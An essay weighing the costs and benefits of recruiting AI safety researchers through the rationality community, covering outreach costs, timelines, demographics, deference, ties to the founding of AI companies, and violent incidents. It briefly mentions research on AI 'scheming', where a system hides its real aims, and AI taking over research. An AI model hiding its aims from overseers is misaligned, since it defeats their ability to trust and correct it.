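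In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave CFAR $150,000, mostly because Habryka judged that its introductory workshops had done a lot of good. He credited them with giving many passive members of the community strong ties to people working on existential risk. But the founding staff had left, and the remaining staff seemed to him less interested in these workshops, so he doubted that the benefits would continue. He also disclosed that he was technically an employee of CFAR, which provided operational support to LessWrong.

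There is less evidence about the teenage camps, though it includes the seven mentions of ESPR in the 2023 funder survey. Habryka, who had visited SPARC, was struck by the students' altruism and ambition. The camps select from applicants, so the students presumably had some of that altruism before they arrived.

### Outreach that starts with AI

Videos, courses, university AI safety groups and career advisers can explain the danger from AI in the first hour. University groups and 80,000 Hours outranked Yudkowsky's writing in the 2023 survey, but it didn't compare costs. At the $150,000 benchmark, the formula gives the effect that each kind of outreach needs to break even:

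| Outreach | Cost per person | Rise in chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety video, per view | about $0.20 | 1 in 750,000 |
| HPMOR set, delivery within Russia | $5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| HPMOR set, 2019 grant | $43 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Rationality workshop place (invented cost) | $3,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Future Academy fellowship | $11,000 | 1 in 14 |

The video figure comes from another grant in the same 2019 round, $39,000 to Robert Miles, whose YouTube videos explaining AI alignment averaged about 20,000 views at the time. The figure assumes that the grant paid for ten videos. Future Academy, a fellowship meant to help people into careers with more impact, spent $229,726, including salaries. It estimated its cost at about $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". That works out to about 23 contributions from about 21 fellows, so one contribution can't mean one additional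 person in the field, and the $10,000 isn't comparable with the $150,000 benchmark.

Videos may not be the best choice even though they cost little per person, because someone who watches for ten minutes and then moves on is much less likely to change career than a student who applied for a fellowship. But Thomas-Walters found that direct programmes have not published good evidence of their effect on careers either.

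The reading experiments and Soares's talk at Harvard provide slightly more evidence about beliefs. No one seems to have published a similar before-and-after survey of people given HPMOR, though one would cost little more than the postage.

Direct outreach also gets feedback sooner. A course organiser can find out within months whether students have applied for anything, and change the course if they haven't, while someone who gives novels to 16-year-olds may wait a decade. But direct outreach now sends many of its recruits into a crowded field, where an extra applicant of average ability will usually fail to get a place or take one from someone equally good. Unless the field creates more posts, the $150,000 benchmark is too high for most beginners, however they arrived.

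### Slower recruits and short timelines

With so many applicants, the case for rationality outreach depends more on the quality of the people it brings in than on their number. Habryka argues that the early case for worrying about AI was hard to test by experiment, so people had to judge it by logic and by analogy with other subjects. He thinks that took a group with unusual habits of thought. A field full of people who had learned only the conclusions might do a lot of work on the wrong problems. If one careful researcher is worth ten ordinary ones, a programme that recruits a tenth as many people does equally well.

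It is much less clear that this route produces such people. A former CFAR instructor, applying to the fund in the same round, wrote that most people in the Bay Area's AI risk community seemed to make "model-free" decisions, relying on others to tell them what to do and why. That is one person's impression, but she knew the community well, and its members had read more rationality writing than almost anyone. Samin agreed with a reader that most of the novel's effect comes from "a fun attraction to adjacent ideas" rather than from what the book teaches, and he thinks it makes technically minded readers more inclined to act on their values. If he is right, the recruits may be more motivated without being better thinkers. It would help to compare the research of people who came through rationality writing with that of equally able people who came through AI courses, though judges would have to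 agree on what good research is.

Time is the other objection. Suppose a teenager who reads HPMOR takes eight years to start useful work, and a graduate who takes an AI safety course needs two. If there is some chance each year that it becomes too late for new people to help, because AI has already caused a catastrophe or has taken over the research, the six-year delay lowers the value of the slower recruit:

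| Chance each year that it becomes too late | Chance the slower recruit starts in time | Chance the faster recruit starts in time | Slower recruits needed to match one faster recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 17% | 64% | 3.8 |
| 40% | 2% | 36% | 21 |

At 5% a year, recruits from the slower route need to be only modestly better or cheaper. At 40%, they would have to be 21 times as good or cost a twenty-first as much. A book that costs $5 to deliver might still meet that standard, but a camp or workshop for teenagers almost certainly couldn't.

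The delay can be shorter than eight years. Alex Turner won his AI safety internship two years after reading HPMOR. Some of the novel's possible benefits also don't require a career change. Samin hopes that Russian machine-learning researchers who know the book will be easier to persuade not to build something dangerous. By August 2024, his team had given hundreds of sets of the book to students of computer science and machine learning.

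Short timelines are a much stronger argument against giving books to more schoolchildren than against contacting students who already have them. A 17-year-old who received a set in December 2022 is now about 21 and may be choosing a first job or a doctorate.

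## What are the costs of recruiting through this community?

The largest possible harm is that the community helped start the companies now building the AI it fears. There is good evidence that it helped, but whether this was harmful overall depends on how AI would have developed otherwise. Recruiting this way also brings in a narrow group, some of whom accept conclusions they can't defend, and it may keep safety researchers apart from others who study harm from AI. The evidence for these smaller problems is patchy, and some of it might look the same in any small field.

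### A narrow group, and the people it puts off

About nine in ten respondents to LessWrong's 2012 census were men. The site still seems to be a better route in for men than for women. In the 2024 EA Survey, men were about twice as likely as women to have first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. This compares the share of men with the share of women, so the movement having more men doesn't explain the gap.

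One effective altruist has described how LessWrong's culture delayed her concern about AI. She read a lot of the forum in the summer of 2011 and could see how a badly designed AI might be the end of everything. But she cared about global health and didn't want AI to compete with it for funding. Donating to MIRI seemed to be the only way to help, and she didn't understand MIRI's work. The people involved also all seemed to be "California tech guys". She started to take the danger seriously only in 2017, when a friend who had worked at MIRI in its early days became very worried about how soon powerful AI might arrive. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit who had pledged part of her income to charity.

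So six years passed between her first exposure and her conversion. Culture was only part of the reason, because by 2017 she could also find AI policy projects that made sense to her. She didn't move into AI work herself, but she began encouraging others to consider it.

Another effective altruist read the Sequences around 2012 and accepted the argument, but for years resented AI's prominence in the movement. They thought a more conventional movement would win wider support and save more children from malaria. The essays were also very insistent but gave readers little to do except prove their commitment by moving to Berkeley or paying for cryonics.

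Two people are too few to show how common such reactions are. The 2020 funder survey found more bad feeling towards rationalist organisations and writing than towards others, but it covered only people who had stayed.

A narrow membership is probably a bigger problem for politics than for research. A few hundred people with similar backgrounds might solve a technical problem, but a law needs support from many kinds of voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Few women work in AI safety, but in a 2025 Seismic poll the article cites, women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Most of these women probably weren't thinking of extinction, which ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic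 group.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people worried about extinction should ally with those worried about jobs, surveillance and children, because Congress will respond to whichever groups organise. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees because he expects a popular movement to drop the concern about extinction, which he believes should be central. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could ruin both.

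The career of John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, gives each of them some support. He knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* in 2023, and he now runs an organisation that explains the danger to the general public. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He has said he regrets those words. His case shows that Yudkowsky's argument can reach people outside the usual group who haven't read essays on bias, but also that new advocates can damage the cause.

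Giving away HPMOR doesn't stop anyone from running a campaign for parents or trade unions. Reaching a narrow audience is therefore a problem mainly if rationality outreach takes money from broader efforts, or if its culture makes outsiders think AI risk is not a subject for them.

### Conclusions taken on trust

A commenter pointed out that the woman who changed her mind in 2017 had done so because of a friend's feelings, rather than any argument or expert. She agreed, and said that people often have arbitrary reasons for choosing which arguments to examine.

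Insiders have made a similar criticism of organised outreach. Clubs, retreats and workshops on AI risk multiplied in 2022 and 2023, and many of the people running them knew little about machine learning. Because these organisers wanted participants to work on the problem, they had a reason to prefer persuasive arguments to sound ones. An organiser might quote researchers' average estimate of the danger without mentioning that the estimates vary enormously. In a reading group, members may skim the text, go along with whoever leads the discussion, and leave believing the conclusion even though the argument confused them.

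Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has commented that few people can make a case for working on AI risk that he doesn't find obviously flawed. Shah works on the problem himself, so he is criticizing the arguments rather than the conclusion.

Nobody seems to have measured how well recruits know the arguments against their own views. The concerned participants in the 2023 debates with forecasters could summarise the sceptics' case well, but they were experts who had spent weeks arguing with sceptics. A student group could test newcomers with an "ideological Turing test" at the start and end of a course. Students would write the case against worrying about AI risk, and sceptics would try to tell their essays from ones written by real sceptics. If sceptics could still pick out the students' essays at the end, the course would have taught its conclusion better than the debate.

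Some deference is harmless. A programmer can build good tools for monitoring AI systems without being able to defend an estimate of the chance of extinction. Deference can do more harm among people who decide what the field should study, because a mistaken idea of the risk from AI can lead to years of work on the wrong problem.

The community's usual reply is that it values open disagreement, and its members' estimates do vary a great deal. In May 2021, Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Their employers included MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people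 deploying them intended. He received 44 replies:

| | Too little safety research | AI systems not doing what was intended |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer he quotes | 1.9% | 2% |
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | about 30% | about 40% |
| Highest answer he quotes | 98% | 96% |

If these people had all copied the community's gloomiest writers, their answers would have clustered near the top. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. In 2017 he guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the danger from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58%) did.

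The table somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because people read the questions differently. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but thought a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. There were also signs of agreement within the Future of Humanity Institute, where two people gave 10% for both questions and two strategy researchers gave almost the same numbers. They may have shared evidence, influenced one another, or chosen a round number.

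LessWrong's voters also reward dissent. A long post of objections to Yudkowsky's pessimism, from March 2023, has 363 points, compared with 276 for his own appeal to shut down AI development, posted there a few weeks later. Those scores would be unlikely if voters punished disagreement with the forum's founder.

However, the survey went to established researchers, and newcomers could each be copying a different mentor. People who disagree about the chance of disaster may also agree too easily about what to study. Transformer's earlier article on the field's insularity describes a paper on "scheming", which is when an AI system hides its real aims. The researchers behind it warned that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the studies claiming to find scheming. Because its members already expect very powerful AI soon, they may read too much into what they see, as some scientists did when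 they tried to teach language to apes about fifty years ago. The critics take scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

Funding can have a similar effect. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model, misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Even if he is wrong about the research, he may be right that a few people strongly influence what newcomers work on.

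### Distance from other research on AI

AI ethics is the study of harm that AI systems already do, such as treating some groups unfairly or making decisions that nobody has to answer for. Its researchers seldom write papers with AI safety researchers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected more than 100,000 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then examined which of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers had written together.

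They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their figures for each field imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 between ethics researchers, and 17 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half would have stayed within one field.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of the concentration must come from a few people writing with a great many others, as happens in most sciences.

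The study can't show that the rationality community caused the gap. Roytburg and Miller selected papers by subject, so many of the safety authors may never have read LessWrong. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where the community publishes much of its work. They didn't compare the gap with gaps between other neighbouring specialities, which may be just as wide. About half of the authors in the network had published work matching keywords from both fields, so the subjects overlap more than the social ties do.

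Better evidence about the community comes from how its members publish. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities avoid academic conferences and journals. They usually told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, even people who work on alignment professionally must first win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

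Speed is the main argument for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Academics also helped create the distance between themselves and the community. Krueger said that until quite recently, most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The early community could hardly have relied on reviewers who thought its subject was absurd, but that excuse is weaker now that alignment is popular in computer science departments.

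Linking safety so closely to extinction may also put off people who would otherwise help. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found in searches up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and others covered problems such as deliberate attacks and poor monitoring. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting safety as a project to prevent extinction could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general.

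Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that plenty of safety research doesn't depend on believing in an AI catastrophe. The range of work they found is partly due to their search terms. They looked for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a method for sorting images despite mislabelled examples could count. They also didn't ask anyone whether talk of extinction had put them off. They still want research on extinction to continue, as one part of a wider field.

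Other critics think the focus on extinction does harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, argued in *Wired* that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller cite her article for what they call the distraction argument, which is that worry about unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect rationalism, effective altruism and several futurist movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same utopian hopes drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

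The distraction argument depends on where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives to AI safety because of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention or malaria nets, in which case research on biased algorithms has lost no funding. Attention in newspapers and parliaments is more limited, so the argument is stronger there. But extinction still came last in Seismic's poll, so any distraction has had little effect on the public. As for the history, many rationalists now want governments to stop the race, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their ideas simply promote it. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about the people who founded the companies.

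### Helping to found the AI companies

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was interested in AGI well before the Sequences existed. He told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and then first predicted human-level machine intelligence by about 2028. He took the prediction seriously, so he started a doctorate in AI in 2003. He met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the following year.

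The community helped Legg and Hassabis fund DeepMind. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel invested in the company. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, invested in later rounds and came to own about 1% of DeepMind. Hassabis himself was "never part of the Singularity crowd", according to a passage from Mallaby quoted in another essay titled *Book review*, but he shared the belief that a single team would have the best chance of building AI safely.

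OpenAI began in 2015 partly because others did not trust DeepMind. Elon Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 but lost to Google. He later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and Hassabis felt that Musk had used what he heard there to help set up a rival. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the community's worries to a wide audience, was also part of the motivation, according to Transformer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, but the introduction to Thiel supports his claim about DeepMind's funding.

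Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Their leader, Dario Amodei, was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into technical research. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, were early investors. People have also moved to the company from the movement's institutions. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy after more than six years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

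In these accounts, the community mostly provides introductions, investors and a reason to think AGI is important. No account describes a founder who took up AI because of an essay on cognitive bias. If Yudkowsky had written only about bias, he would have had little reason to meet Legg at a conference on the singularity.

People in the community disagree sharply about whether recruiting through it did net harm. Critics say that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up the development of large language models, and that competition forces even cautious companies to put profit first. One LessWrong user concluded that Yudkowsky had made the situation "dramatically worse by his own standards". Another replied that things had turned out much better than expected, because AGI might otherwise have come from a financial firm or from a technology company that didn't care about the danger.

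Legg takes a middle position on whether DeepMind has done more for safety or for AI's capabilities. Asked about this on Patel's podcast, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said he didn't know. He thought DeepMind had sped up capabilities, but perhaps only a bit, since several groups often reach the same idea at about the same time. He also said DeepMind had always had a safety group, which made the subject more respectable. Its first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, would only do the work part-time because he feared for his career. As a founder of DeepMind, Legg has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but his claims were modest.

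Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* questions this, because Mallaby's own account suggests that Musk and Altman started the race for personal reasons that had little to do with pressure from China.

Tallinn has responded to the criticism that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it. He thinks AI would have arrived nearly as fast without his money. But he accepts that the criticism is fair if he treats his choice as a policy for everyone who reasons as he does, since many such investors together could noticeably speed up AI.

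To settle their disagreement, the two sides need to know how many years of preparation are lost because of these companies, and how much having worried people in charge reduces the risk. Nobody has good estimates of either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the companies people would have built dangerously powerful AI in 2040, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The companies bring the date forward by four years, and each lost year adds two percentage points, so the risk rises to 28%. If having worried people in charge then cuts the risk by a quarter, it falls to 21%, and the companies have done slight harm. If it cuts the risk by half, it falls to 14%, and they have done a lot of good.

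The same uncertainty affects the value of recruiting someone today. The cost estimates for outreach count every additional recruit as a gain. If one recruit in five ends up speeding up AI, and does as much harm as another does good, then the five together do only as much good as three helpful recruits, and the cost of achieving that good is two-thirds higher per helpful recruit than estimated. It isn't always obvious which recruits are speeding up AI, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

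### Fraud, violence and reputation

Sam Bankman-Fried of the FTX exchange was one of effective altruism's largest donors and gave money to AI safety. FTX also bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He came from effective altruism rather than rationality writing, but Transformer argues that AI safety and effective altruism are now very hard to separate in the public's mind.

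The rationalist community has a closer connection to the Zizians, a small, extreme group that formed on its fringes in the Bay Area. Prosecutors have charged people linked to the group over several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. The group had turned against the community's institutions years earlier, and police arrested some members at a protest outside a CFAR event in 2019.

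On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have led to little violence against oil executives, and suggests that political organising gives angry people a better alternative to violence. Recruiters can't prevent every such act, but they can make clear that the argument for taking AI risk seriously doesn't justify hurting people.
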